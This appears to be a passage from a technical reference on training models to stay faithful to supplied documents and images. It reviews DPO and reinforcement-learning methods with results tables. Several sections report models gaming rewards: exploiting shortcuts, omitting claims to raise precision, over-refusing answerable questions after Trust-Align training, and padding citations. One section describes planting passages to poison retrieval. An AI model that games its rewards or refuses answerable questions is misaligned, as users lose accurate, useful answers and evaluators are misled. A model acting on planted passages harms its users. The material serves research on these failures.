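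What a model learned in training can interfere with answering from a supplied document. The model also has to detect when the document lacks the answer, even if it learned the answer in training.

### One pair with a false document

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) build preference pairs from passages they deliberately made false. One passage describes the England footballer Bobby Moore as American and names Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician, as president of the United States. The question is who is head of state of the country where Moore holds citizenship.

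| | Reasoning | Final answer | Factual? | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Moore is a US citizen, and Komšić heads the US | Željko Komšić | No | Yes |
| Rejected | Moore is a UK citizen, and Charles III heads the UK | Charles III | Yes | No |

Suppose that before training, with the passage in the prompt, the model is six times as likely to write the rejected answer as the chosen one. DPO multiplies the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by $e$ raised to the gap between their log-ratios. A gap of 5 multiplies the odds by about 148, which makes the chosen answer about 25 times as likely as the rejected one.

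The two answers have the same form and nearly the same length, so the model cannot learn much from either feature. But every chosen answer is false and every rejected one is true, so the model could learn to prefer falsehoods instead of learning to follow the passage. Bi and colleagues checked for this by testing four trained models on TruthfulQA without passages. The share of questions on which a model picked the single correct answer changed by between −2.0 and +0.6 points, so the models do not seem to have learned a general preference for falsehoods.

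### Questions where document and memory conflict

Bi and colleagues produced their pairs in three steps:

1. They collected facts about well-known people and places from Wikidata, a public database, so that models would probably remember them.
2. GPT-4 wrote a passage around each fact. A program then replaced the key name, in all its forms, with another of the same type.
3. Templates turned the altered facts into the chosen answer and the original facts into the rejected one.

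The table shows how often Qwen2-7B gave the passage's answer. Some questions need one fact and others a chain of two to four.

| | One fact, altered | Chain, one fact altered | Chain, all facts altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.0% | 21.7% | 10.0% |
| With a special prompt | 58.0% | 43.3% | 31.0% |
| Fine-tuned on chosen answers only | 24.8% | 21.9% | 11.5% |
| Context-DPO | 74.3% | 61.2% | 54.9% |

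The paper's headline gain of 280% is the average relative improvement for this model, which started very low. Llama-2-7B, which already followed the passages much more often, improved by 35%. On a different set of altered passages, based on questions typed into Google, prompting alone raised Qwen2's score from 54.8% to 87.0%, and Context-DPO reached 92.5%.

More capable models gave the passage's answer less often. Llama-2-7B gave it on 61.5% of the one-fact questions, Llama-3-8B on 35.8% and GPT-4o on only 12.1%. These rates depend heavily on the scoring, though. Bi and colleagues gave no credit to an answer that also mentioned the original fact. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, accepted any answer that contained the passage's version and reported 52.2% for GPT-4o on the same type of question.

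Si and colleagues' method, CANOE, replaces pairs with online reinforcement learning. GPT-4o writes 10,000 short questions with passages. Half of the passages are false, and the rest are true but vary in difficulty. The false ones are included because, according to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), if a model can already answer most of its training questions without the passages, it learns to rely on memory and ignore them.

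For each question, the model writes some reasoning, a long answer in full sentences and a short answer of a few words. If the question is where Super Mario comes from, the long answer might be "Super Mario originated from Japan" and the short one "Japan". The reward is the sum of three parts, each worth 0 or 1:

- *Accuracy:* the short answer matches the known answer exactly.
- *Proxy:* the model answers the question again with its own long answer in place of the passage, and gets it right.
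- *Format:* the response has all three parts in the right order.

The model writes seven responses to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The proxy reward makes it easy to check a long answer without a verifier, though a long answer that added an invented sales figure for the game would still earn full marks. Without this reward, training scored only the short answers, and the model learned to copy fragments of the passage even when the task called for full sentences. The quality of its long answers fell to 23.5 out of 100, compared with 79.7 for CANOE.

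Si and colleagues also retrained Context-DPO for comparison. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. The first four rows show the share of correct answers, and the last two show the share of texts in which a verifier found no unsupported statement.

| Test | Before training | Context-DPO | CANOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered passages of the kind Context-DPO trains on | 58.2% | 72.9% | 80.9% |
| The same questions with true passages | 59.3% | 59.5% | 84.9% |
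| Science questions, multiple choice, altered passages | 52.0% | 37.5% | 74.6% |
| Questions with retrieved web passages | 44.8% | 43.8% | 51.7% |
| News summaries | 64.2% | 65.2% | 74.4% |
| Long answers from one passage | 58.5% | 59.1% | 64.9% |

Context-DPO improved the model on questions like those it trained on, made it much worse at following altered passages on the science questions, and changed little elsewhere. The model apparently learned a habit specific to one kind of question. CANOE's wider range of passages seems to help. When Si and colleagues replaced the false passages with true ones, accuracy on short answers fell from 73.1% to 67.8%. In their tests, supervised fine-tuning also raised the first row to 70.3%, which conflicts with Bi and colleagues' finding that it hardly helps.

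Part of CANOE's reported average gain of 22.6 points comes from a change in answer format. On true passages, the share of answers that matched the correct answer word for word rose from 11.4% to 82.7%, mostly because the model learned to give only the answer. If a response only has to contain the correct answer, the average gain across all tests is 16.2 points.

A more direct reward comes from asking a model whether the passage supports the answer, "regardless of whether it seems factually correct". *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) added this to a reward for correct answers. The trained model became better at following altered science passages that it had not trained on, but slightly less accurate on other tasks.

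### Citations and questions that the documents cannot answer

Every question in CANOE's training set has an answer in its passage, so the reward never teaches the model to recognise a passage without one. Trust-Align, the method in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024), covers this case. The model receives a question and five retrieved documents, and has to cite a document for each statement. Trust-Align treats five types of error as hallucinations:

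- leaving out claims that the correct answer should contain;
- answering when the documents do not contain the answer;
- refusing when they do;
- adding unnecessary citations;
- citing documents that do not support the statement.

A question counts as answerable if the documents support at least one claim in its reference answer. For an answerable question, GPT-4 writes the chosen answer from the supported claims and their citations. For an unanswerable question, the chosen answer is a fixed apology for not finding an answer in the search results. The rejected answers are real mistakes by a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which made at least one of the five errors on about 40,000 of 70,000 prompts. Song and colleagues kept roughly the worst half, which gave 19,000 pairs.

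They compared the result with FRONT, an earlier method that trains models to cite but does not train them to refuse. The counts below are for Llama-3-8B and are calculated from the published answer rates and refusal scores. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions, QAMPARI has questions with many correct answers, and ELI5 has the Reddit questions that WebGPT also used.

| | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
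|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered, FRONT | 609 of 610 | 295 of 295 | 207 of 207 |
| Answerable questions answered, Trust-Align | 416 of 610 | 147 of 295 | 73 of 207 |
| Unanswerable questions refused, FRONT | 8 of 338 | 0 of 705 | 5 of 793 |
| Unanswerable questions refused, Trust-Align | 219 of 338 | 628 of 705 | 711 of 793 |
| Citation score, FRONT | 66.1 | 20.4 | 44.7 |
| Citation score, Trust-Align | 88.3 | 58.8 | 50.2 |

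Trust-Align turned a model that answered nearly everything into one that usually refuses when it should, and it improved the model's citations. But the trained model also refused about a third of the answerable questions on ASQA, half on QAMPARI and almost two thirds on ELI5. The paper's combined score still rose because it weights refusals, answer content and citations equally. Prompting was no better, since the model without this training answered fewer than 4% of questions on each dataset when told to refuse if necessary.

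Without the refusal examples, Llama-3-8B answered every ASQA question, and its citation score fell from 88.3 to 81.4. The preference pairs mattered less than the refusal examples. Supervised fine-tuning alone beat FRONT's combined score by 9.8 points on ASQA, 32.1 on QAMPARI and 17.7 on ELI5, and training on the preference pairs with DPO added another 2.8, 4.0 and 0.04 points.

Unanswerable questions also have to resemble the answerable ones. For *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each passage, with and without the key information. Of the 39 models they tested, 35 were much more likely to answer without evidence than to refuse when they had it. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with online reinforcement learning on questions that need several facts and questions that need one.

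| Training data | Several facts: answers without evidence | Several facts: refuses despite evidence | One fact: answers without evidence | One fact: refuses despite evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 6.5% | 45.4% | 6.0% |
| All several-fact questions answerable, all one-fact questions unanswerable | 63.4% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 61.7% |
| The reverse | 3.3% | 95.6% | 83.2% | 1.1% |
| Both versions of every question | 18.1% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 7.7% |

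In the second and third rows, the model learned to recognise the type of question instead of reading the passage. A model could easily learn the same shortcut in any project that takes its answerable questions from one dataset and its refusals from another, and a test on those two datasets would not reveal it.

Recent work on citations tries to stop models from gaming the reward. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) found that in 81.8% of cases, models given five documents for a biomedical question cited only the first two. A reward for complete citations would discourage this, but a model could earn it by citing everything, so *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which also rewards abstention, subtracts a penalty for irrelevant citations. The standard of support can also be loose. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the instructions for the model that judges citations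 let a statement count as fully supported if the source backs "most" of it, whereas GopherCite's annotators had to be convinced of the whole answer.

### Summaries that the source implies

Summaries do not need a refusal option, but a model can avoid errors by leaving things out. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used an entailment model as the reward, training T5 models on one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. For an article $x$ and a summary $y$, the reward is

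$$(1-\alpha)\,\log P(x \text{ implies } y) \;-\; \alpha\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the tie to the reference model. Suppose two summaries were equally probable before training, and the entailment model gives one a 90% chance of being implied and the other 50%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the ideal trained model writes the first $(0.9/0.5)^9$, or about 200, times as often as the second. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the exponent is 4 and the factor about 10.

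People rated summaries of 100 articles by answering yes-or-no questions, with "no" for even a slight fault. Roit and colleagues also allowed different amounts of randomness in the two trained models' writing.

| | Before reinforcement learning | $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, according to the entailment model | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Supported, according to people | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
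| Covers the important points | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

Human raters also found a large improvement, although the entailment model accepted many summaries that they did not. Summaries became up to 18% shorter, yet raters thought they covered the important points better, perhaps because invented details no longer took up space.

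The model's summaries lost detail during training. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose verdict changed, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27, the model had dropped a detail such as a time, a place or a reason. One summary said that police had arrested two people "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy's death at a water park, and a later version left out the suspected crime. In 13, the model had replaced a detail with something vaguer, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. These losses are minor in a one-sentence summary, but they could matter in a legal or medical one. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, shortened its summaries much more, to half the length of the human-written ones.

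Most of the remaining errors were small additions, such as names and job titles. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, which Roit and colleagues accept as true, but the article never mentions his job. The entailment model classified most such additions as supported, possibly because it also relied on facts learned in training.

Other rewards are designed to protect detail directly. *SUMONE* (2026), which summarizes an AI agent's past work, hides parts of the history and has a model reconstruct them from the summary. It rewards both the accuracy and the completeness of the reconstruction, then subtracts a penalty for length, because completeness alone would favour very long summaries. Lakara and colleagues showed that preference pairs can also work without such a reward, using inserted errors, and Ye and colleagues showed the same using two imperfect metrics.

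General preference training can instead make models less faithful to a supplied document. Zahraei and colleagues asked models to summarize 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for one claim, which was true in one version and false or contentious in the other. They measured how much less often a model reported the claim as written when it was false or contentious than when it was true. For Tulu-3 70B, whose developers released the model from each stage of training, this gap grew from 4.2 points after supervised fine-tuning to 31.2 after DPO. On sensitive subjects such as health misinformation and social bias, the share of summaries that reversed the document's claim without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

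Zahraei and colleagues suggest that ordinary preference data marks faithful summaries of objectionable documents as "rejected". The evidence for this is mixed. In their own training runs, removing the safety data narrowed the gap by 7.5 points on sensitive subjects but by only 1.6 overall. Tulu 3's reward model also usually scored faithful summaries higher, though less reliably on sensitive subjects (78.6% of pairs) than on matters of opinion (97.4%). Still, rebuilding the pairs so that the faithful summary was always "chosen" worked fairly well, reducing the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

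### False and planted documents

A model trained to follow its documents may repeat whatever someone puts in them. Context-DPO measures this directly, because its test passages are all false. Training raised the share of one-fact passages that Qwen2 followed from 24.0% to 74.3%, which made it three times as likely to repeat a false statement about a well-known person or place. Before training, the model's memory of these facts partly protected it against false passages, and training removed much of that protection. The model never had this protection for obscure facts.

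Attackers can exploit a model's trust in supplied documents. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that planted five passages per question in a collection of millions succeeded about 90% of the time. It also points out that groundedness tests cannot expose the attack, because an answer taken faithfully from a planted passage scores well on them.

Ignoring documents is no safer as a general rule. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found that misleading health documents made answers considerably worse, but helpful ones often made them better than they were with no documents. When document and memory disagree and one of them is right, following the document is the better choice if the document is right more than half the time. That is likely for a company's own manuals or recent news, but much less likely on the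 open web, where an attacker can choose which questions to target.

Context-DPO and CANOE both roughly preserved accuracy on questions asked without a document, which suggests that these methods leave the model's knowledge intact. But those results don't show what the model does when it is given a false document.

Screening the documents is a better approach. *Trustworthy RAG* puts a checker between the search system and the model to look for false claims, signs of planted text and disagreement between documents. The health study likewise concludes that improving the model alone is not enough.

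Zahraei and colleagues distinguish reporting from advising. A model asked to summarize what a document claims should report the claim, but a model asked "should I drink bleach?" should intervene regardless of what the document says. They still count a summary as faithful if the model adds a clearly separate note that the claim is false. In the Bobby Moore example, the model could answer that, according to the passage, the head of state is Željko Komšić, then add that the passage is wrong about both Moore and the United States.

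Context-DPO's training pairs contain no answers like this, and its scoring would give this answer no credit if the note mentioned Charles III. Instructions can also discourage such notes. When Zahraei and colleagues instructed Gemma-3 12B to summarize without adding outside knowledge or opinions, its faithfulness on sensitive social subjects fell by 26.3 points, because without that instruction it had often reported the claim and added a disclaimer. Developers who want answers that are both grounded in the document and accompanied by a warning therefore need training pairs in which the chosen answer has both.

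## When answers must match an image

A vision-language model writes text in response to a picture and a prompt. When a user asks for a description, the picture is the source that the answer must match. The most studied failure is *object hallucination*, in which the model mentions an object that isn't in the picture. Models also get colours, numbers and positions wrong, but a program can check objects much more easily than these details.

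### How CHAIR counts invented objects

The usual measure is CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, devised for one-sentence captions. It has two versions:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentions of objects not in the picture}}{\text{all mentions of objects}}, \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with at least one such object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

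The original covers 80 kinds of object from COCO, a collection of labelled photographs. A program searches each caption for these objects, using a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person and a rule that a "hot dog" is not a dog. An object counts as present if it appears in either the photograph's labels or the captions people wrote for it. Both are necessary because people don't mention everything they see, and the labels include dining tables but not coffee tables.

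One system in the study wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" about a picture without a bench. One of the three objects is wrong, so $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ is 0.33 and $\mathrm{CHAIR}_s$ is 1. A second system left out the bench and scored 0 on both. But CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, gave the caption with the bench a higher score, 0.87 against 0.54. Training on such a score can increase hallucination. When reinforcement learning raised one system's CIDEr score, the share of its captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

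CHAIR does not count wrong colours or any object outside its list. Like claim precision, it also does not penalise omissions. Rohrbach and colleagues cite research in which visually impaired people differed over whether they wanted captions to be complete or correct.

Two tests apply CHAIR to longer descriptions. Object HalBench usually uses 300 COCO photographs. AMBER has 1,004 pictures with their own labels and also measures coverage, the share of the labelled objects that a description mentions. Unless stated otherwise, the percentages below for these tests are the share of answers with at least one invented object.

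### RLHF-V and corrected descriptions

Annotators find long descriptions of an image hard to rank, because each may get different details wrong, such as the people in one and a clock in another. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) asked annotators to correct descriptions instead. If a model wrote "three dogs on a sofa" about a picture of two dogs, the annotator would change "three" to "two" and leave the rest alone. The corrected description became the chosen answer, and the original became the rejected one.

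The researchers collected corrections for about 1,400 prompts. The corrected answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects made up 41.2% of the corrections, positions 20.3% and numbers 16.5%, so CHAIR would have missed more than half of the errors.

The training method was DPO with extra weight on the corrections. Instead of adding up the log-probabilities of all tokens equally, it scored an answer as

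$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{unchanged}} \log p_t \;+\; \gamma \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{corrected}} \log p_t\Big], \qquad N = n_{\text{unchanged}} + \gamma\, n_{\text{corrected}},$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$, $n$ counts tokens and $\gamma = 5$. In a 60-token answer with 10 corrected tokens, those 10 carry half of the weight instead of a sixth.

Yu and colleagues started from Muffin, a model with 13 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on VQAv2, a set of short questions about pictures with human answers, and then trained it on the corrections. People checked the models' answers to 146 prompts and marked every kind of error:

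| | Any hallucination | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 74.7% | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% |
| Fine-tuned on VQAv2 only | 65.1% | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| Then ordinary DPO on the corrections | 57.5% | 21.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Then DPO with extra weight (RLHF-V) | 55.5% | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% |

The paper's headline reduction of 34.8% is for object errors, and the corrections account for all of it. Hallucinations of any kind fell by 26%, and half of that reduction came from VQAv2 rather than from the corrections. The extra weight made a difference of only two percentage points, or three answers out of 146. On Object HalBench, the rate fell much further, from 50.5% to 12.2%.

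Corrections also seem to use annotators' time efficiently. After training on 200 corrections, the model hallucinated about as often as it did after training on 2,200 ordinary preference labels from another project.

The evidence on lost detail is mixed. GPT-4 rated RLHF-V's answers as more informative than Muffin's on one test (40.0 against 33.4), but scored RLHF-V's detailed descriptions lower on another (75.3 against 79.7). *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* reports an AMBER coverage of 46.1% for RLHF-V but gives no Muffin figure for comparison.

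OpenAI's GPT-4V mentioned about twice as many objects per answer as RLHF-V, so Yu and colleagues tried fine-tuning their model on 1,200 of GPT-4V's descriptions. The fine-tuned model mentioned 1.8 times as many objects as before, but its hallucination rate rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly above Muffin's. It had learned to describe details that it could not reliably recognize, much as FLAME's model did when trained on biographies written with retrieved passages.

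### Learning which text looks better without the picture

In ordinary DPO, both answers in a pair come with the same image. If the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones in style, or mention fewer unlikely things, the model can learn to tell them apart from the words alone.

In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model learns from the pictures in preference data by removing them from 10,000 preference pairs. They trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, once with the pictures and once without. The version trained without pictures did about as well or slightly better on a test of questions about pictures, so the model had apparently learned almost nothing from the pictures in the training data.

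Many object hallucinations come from expectations about language. In one of Rohrbach and colleagues' examples, a system described "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork. A model that looked only at the picture did not predict one, while "fork" was the top guess of a model that saw only the preceding words.

mDPO adds a second comparison, between the same text with an intact picture $m$ and with a damaged one $m'$. Write $h(y \mid m)$ for the log-ratio of answer $y$ when the model sees picture $m$. For each pair, the loss is

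$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mDPO}} = \underbrace{-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w \mid m) - h(y_l \mid m)]\big)}_{\text{two texts, one picture}} \;\underbrace{-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w \mid m) - h(y_w \mid m')]\big)}_{\text{one text, two pictures}} \;\underbrace{-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_w \mid m) - \delta\big)}_{\text{anchor}},$$

with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$.

Suppose that with the intact picture the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The first term is 0.47, as in ordinary DPO. If the model does not use the picture, the chosen answer's log-ratio is also +2 with the damaged picture, so the second term stays at 0.69 however well the model separates the two texts. If the chosen answer's log-ratio with the damaged picture falls to −3, the second term drops to 0.47.

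DPO can make both answers less probable, and the anchor addresses this weakness. If the log-ratios were −1 and −6, the first term would stay at 0.47, but the anchor term would rise from 0.60 to 0.74.

The damaged picture is a random crop of less than 20% of the original. A crop can remove objects that the text mentions. mDPO relies on this effect, which had led Yu and colleagues to stop cropping their training pictures.

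| | Object HalBench | AMBER | Coverage on AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny, before training | 43.0% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| Bunny, DPO | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| Bunny, mDPO | 27.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before training | 54.7% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

mDPO produced far fewer hallucinations than DPO on both models. Bunny paid for this with a loss of 8.2 points of coverage, while LLaVA's coverage hardly changed from where it started. The new comparison did most of the work. Without it, Bunny's rate on Object HalBench was 40.3%, and without the anchor it was 34.3%.

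The damaged picture has to resemble the original. When Wang and colleagues used an unrelated picture, the rate was 40.7%, no better than with no picture comparison. A model doesn't need to check any details to recognise that a text about a kitchen doesn't belong with a photograph of a beach.

Bunny also became much better at detecting when a question wrongly described the picture. Its score on these questions rose from 0.83 to 4.17 out of 6, while DPO raised it to 1.50. The test has only about a dozen such questions.

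### Making corrections learnable

DPO learns little from answers that the model itself would rarely write, such as RLHF-V's corrections. OPA-DPO, the method in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, therefore fine-tunes the model on the corrections first:

1. The model answers 4,800 prompts about pictures.
2. GPT-4V, which also sees a reference answer, corrects each response with as few changes as possible.
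3. The researchers fine-tune the model on both the corrected and the reference answers.
4. DPO starts from the fine-tuned model, preferring both kinds of answer to the original. It also includes an anchor and a picture comparison like mDPO's, with 30% of the pixels hidden instead of a crop.

The researchers measured the problem directly on 200 heavily corrected answers. DPO without the fine-tuning step barely changed the probability of these answers, while the full method raised it considerably. The table shows what each stage contributed for LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER.

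| Training | Answers with an invented object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 52.8% |
| Preference training only | 22.6% | 48.0% |
| Both | 11.6% | 47.9% |

Fine-tuning and preference training each removed about a third of the hallucinations on their own, and together they removed two thirds. Only preference training reduced coverage. A developer who prioritizes detail might therefore stop after fine-tuning, although the error rate would be twice as high as with both stages.

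On yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, the trained model answered "yes" less often. Its "yes" answers were correct more often, with precision rising from 89.1% to 95.6%, but overall accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6% because it also missed more objects that were present.

### Object-aware pairs

CHAIR can also label training data. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025) had a model write two answers about each picture and used an object detector to list what the picture contained. They labeled the answer with the lower $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ as chosen. They dropped ties, which made up nearly 90% of the data, and kept about 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The method needs no annotators or commercial model.

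Lowering $\beta$, the strength of the tie to the reference model, reduced hallucinations but made the model omit more. At $\beta = 0.5$, the hallucination rate on AMBER fell from 35.0% to 18.4% and coverage fell from 51.7% to 48.7%. At $\beta = 0.2$, the rate was 14.7% and coverage was 46.6%. Compagnoni and colleagues consider this a good balance, and it compares well with the REVERSE method, which reached a rate of 10.2% but coverage of only 26.9%.

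One of their examples shows both effects. LLaVA described a woman painting a wall and invented two other people and a chair. After training, it left these out and correctly added that she wears glasses. It also stopped mentioning a couch, though the researchers had not marked the couch as an error.

A detector's mistakes also carry over into the training labels. If it misses a cup, an answer that correctly mentions the cup can be labelled "rejected". Because the pairs were chosen using CHAIR and the main tests also check which objects are mentioned, the results provide little evidence about colours, numbers or positions.

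### Pictures that induce hallucination

A random crop may leave in everything that the model tends to invent. In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for pictures that reliably cause a specific hallucination. They found an object with a detector, masked it, and repeated this until the detector no longer found it. They then had the model describe the masked picture ten times, and kept the picture if at least five descriptions mentioned the missing object.

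The missing objects were usually ones people expect in the scene, such as a sink in a bathroom, a boat on a waterfront or a train on a railway. The preference pairs came from the model's own descriptions of these pictures. The two answers in each pair began with the same text and then differed in one sentence. The chosen sentence mentioned only objects the detector could find, while the rejected one mentioned an object it could not find.

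After this training, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate fell from 52.7% to 4.0% on Object HalBench and from 35.5% to 13.5% on AMBER. Yang and colleagues also built a test of about 800 masked pictures that had fooled several models. LLaVA named the missing object in 68.6% of its descriptions before training and 18.8% afterwards.

Part of that second improvement could come from getting used to masks, but a control experiment suggests that which object is masked also matters. When the researchers masked random objects instead, the rate was 37.2% on masked pictures and 9.3% on Object HalBench's ordinary photographs. Comparing single sentences also helped, since comparing pairs of whole answers gave a rate of 12.5% on Object HalBench.

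LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and newer models start with fewer errors. Training lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 15.0% to 2.8%. Before training, when asked directly whether the object missing from a masked picture was visible, the model wrongly said "yes" only 3.6% of the time, but it named the object in 47.0% of its descriptions. Apparently it could usually detect that the object was missing, but described what such a scene normally contains. After training, it named the missing object in 17.4% of its descriptions.

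Yang and colleagues report no coverage scores, although AMBER provides them. Their evidence that the model kept its other abilities comes from general question-answering tests, which don't show whether its descriptions became less detailed.

They argue that mDPO's picture comparison may discourage detail. Suppose the chosen answer describes a dog, a lawn and a ball, and the damaged picture still shows the dog. Training lowers the probability of the whole answer given the damaged picture, including the true part about the dog. The model may therefore learn to say less whenever it is unsure.

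To test picture comparisons, they added pairs of masked and unmasked pictures to the data from SENTINEL, an earlier method. The hallucination rate on AMBER fell from 14.6% to 6.7%, but accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 78.4% to 77.0%. They did not measure the length of the answers. OPA-DPO's results offer some support for their argument. Removing its picture comparison raised coverage by 2.8 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.8 points in the 13-billion-parameter model, but both models also hallucinated more, and about one description in six got stuck in repetition.

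### Using a caption in the prompt

The model can ignore other parts of its input besides the picture. In *Context Blindness in DPO* (August 2026), Ko, Park and colleagues studied training data that pairs each picture with an accurate caption. The caption should make it easier to tell a true answer from a false one, so the model should prefer the true answer more strongly when it has the caption. After ordinary DPO, the preference was almost equally strong with or without it.

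Let $M$ be the DPO margin, $\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]$, when the prompt includes the caption, and $M_0$ the margin when it does not. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(M) \;-\; \lambda_c \log\sigma(M - M_0) \;-\; \lambda_u \log\sigma(M_0),$$

where $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_u$ are weights between 0.3 and 0.5. The middle term rewards the model for using the caption. The last term stops it from widening the gap simply by getting worse without the caption. Both additions are necessary, since using either one alone gave no clear improvement and often made the results worse.

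On Qwen2-VL-2B, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 16.1% before training, 2.5% after ordinary DPO with captions and 1.6% with the new loss. The new loss thus reduced the rate by 36% relative to DPO, but on 300 pictures that is a difference of about three answers. The paper also claims a 60% reduction in the share of object mentions that are invented, but its table shows a fall from 1.6% to 1.0%, or 38%. On AMBER the relative reduction was smaller, from 17.5% to 16.1%, or 8%.

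Ko and colleagues also tried removing the picture instead of the caption when computing $M_0$, which is closer to mDPO's approach. The rate on Object HalBench was again 1.6%, but on AMBER it was 18.2%, slightly worse than without the new loss. The method therefore seems to teach the model to use a caption, and there is little sign that the model relies more on the picture. The study reports no coverage scores, so some of the remaining gain could come from the model mentioning fewer objects.

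## Measuring and limiting the loss of useful answers

A model can make fewer errors without learning anything by making fewer claims. It can leave claims out of a long answer or replace a short answer with "I don't know". This helps the reader when the omitted claims are wrong but hurts when they are right. The error rate alone cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers also need to count the correct statements that the model omits.

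### Why claim precision rewards saying less

Suppose a model could make $n$ claims in reply to a question, and claim $i$ has probability $p_i$ of being correct. The expected claim precision of the full answer is the average, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i$. Including a claim that is less likely to be correct than the rest lowers this average, so the best answer by this measure contains only the claim most likely to be correct.

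For example, a model might assign a probability of 99% to its claim about a minor chemist's nationality, 97% to her field, 85% to her university and 60% to the year of her degree. Stating all four claims gives an expected precision of 85%. Stating only the nationality gives 99%, but most readers would also want the field and the university.

A model can also score higher by being vague or changing the subject. "She was born in the 1860s" is more likely to be right than "she was born in 1867", and each counts as one claim. In early experiments for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed, but little of it was about Wildes.

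### Rewarding detail and relevance too

The researchers' remedy was a reward with three parts. If an answer $y$ makes $T$ claims and $F$ of them are supported, the reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1} \;+\; \lambda \log(1+F) \;+\; \mu\,\mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first part is claim precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, with each further supported claim adding less than the one before. The third adds $\mu$ if a language model judges the answer better than the reference model's answer. This comparison is meant to catch irrelevant text. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

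The two Marie Curie answers from the start of this reference show what the weights do. The long one has 8 supported claims out of 10, and the short one has 3 out of 3.

| | Precision part | Precision and detail, $\lambda = 0.01$ | Precision and detail, $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Short answer | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

At the lower weight, the short answer still leads slightly. If the judge prefers the long answer, but not the short one, to the reference model's answer, a relevance weight of 0.1 puts the long answer ahead, 0.85 to 0.76.

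Online reinforcement learning needs this reward for every new answer, and the original VeriScore program took about two minutes per answer. The researchers cut the time to under five seconds by running the program's steps in parallel.

For comparison, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of its own answers. For each prompt, they chose the pair with the largest gap in claim precision, which had to exceed 10 percentage points. To keep DPO from shortening the answers, they allowed the lengths within a pair to differ by at most about 10%. The DPO and online runs both started from a copy of the model fine-tuned on its own most precise answers.

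The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred an answer over the untrained model's.

| Training | Claim precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Then online, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Then online, precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
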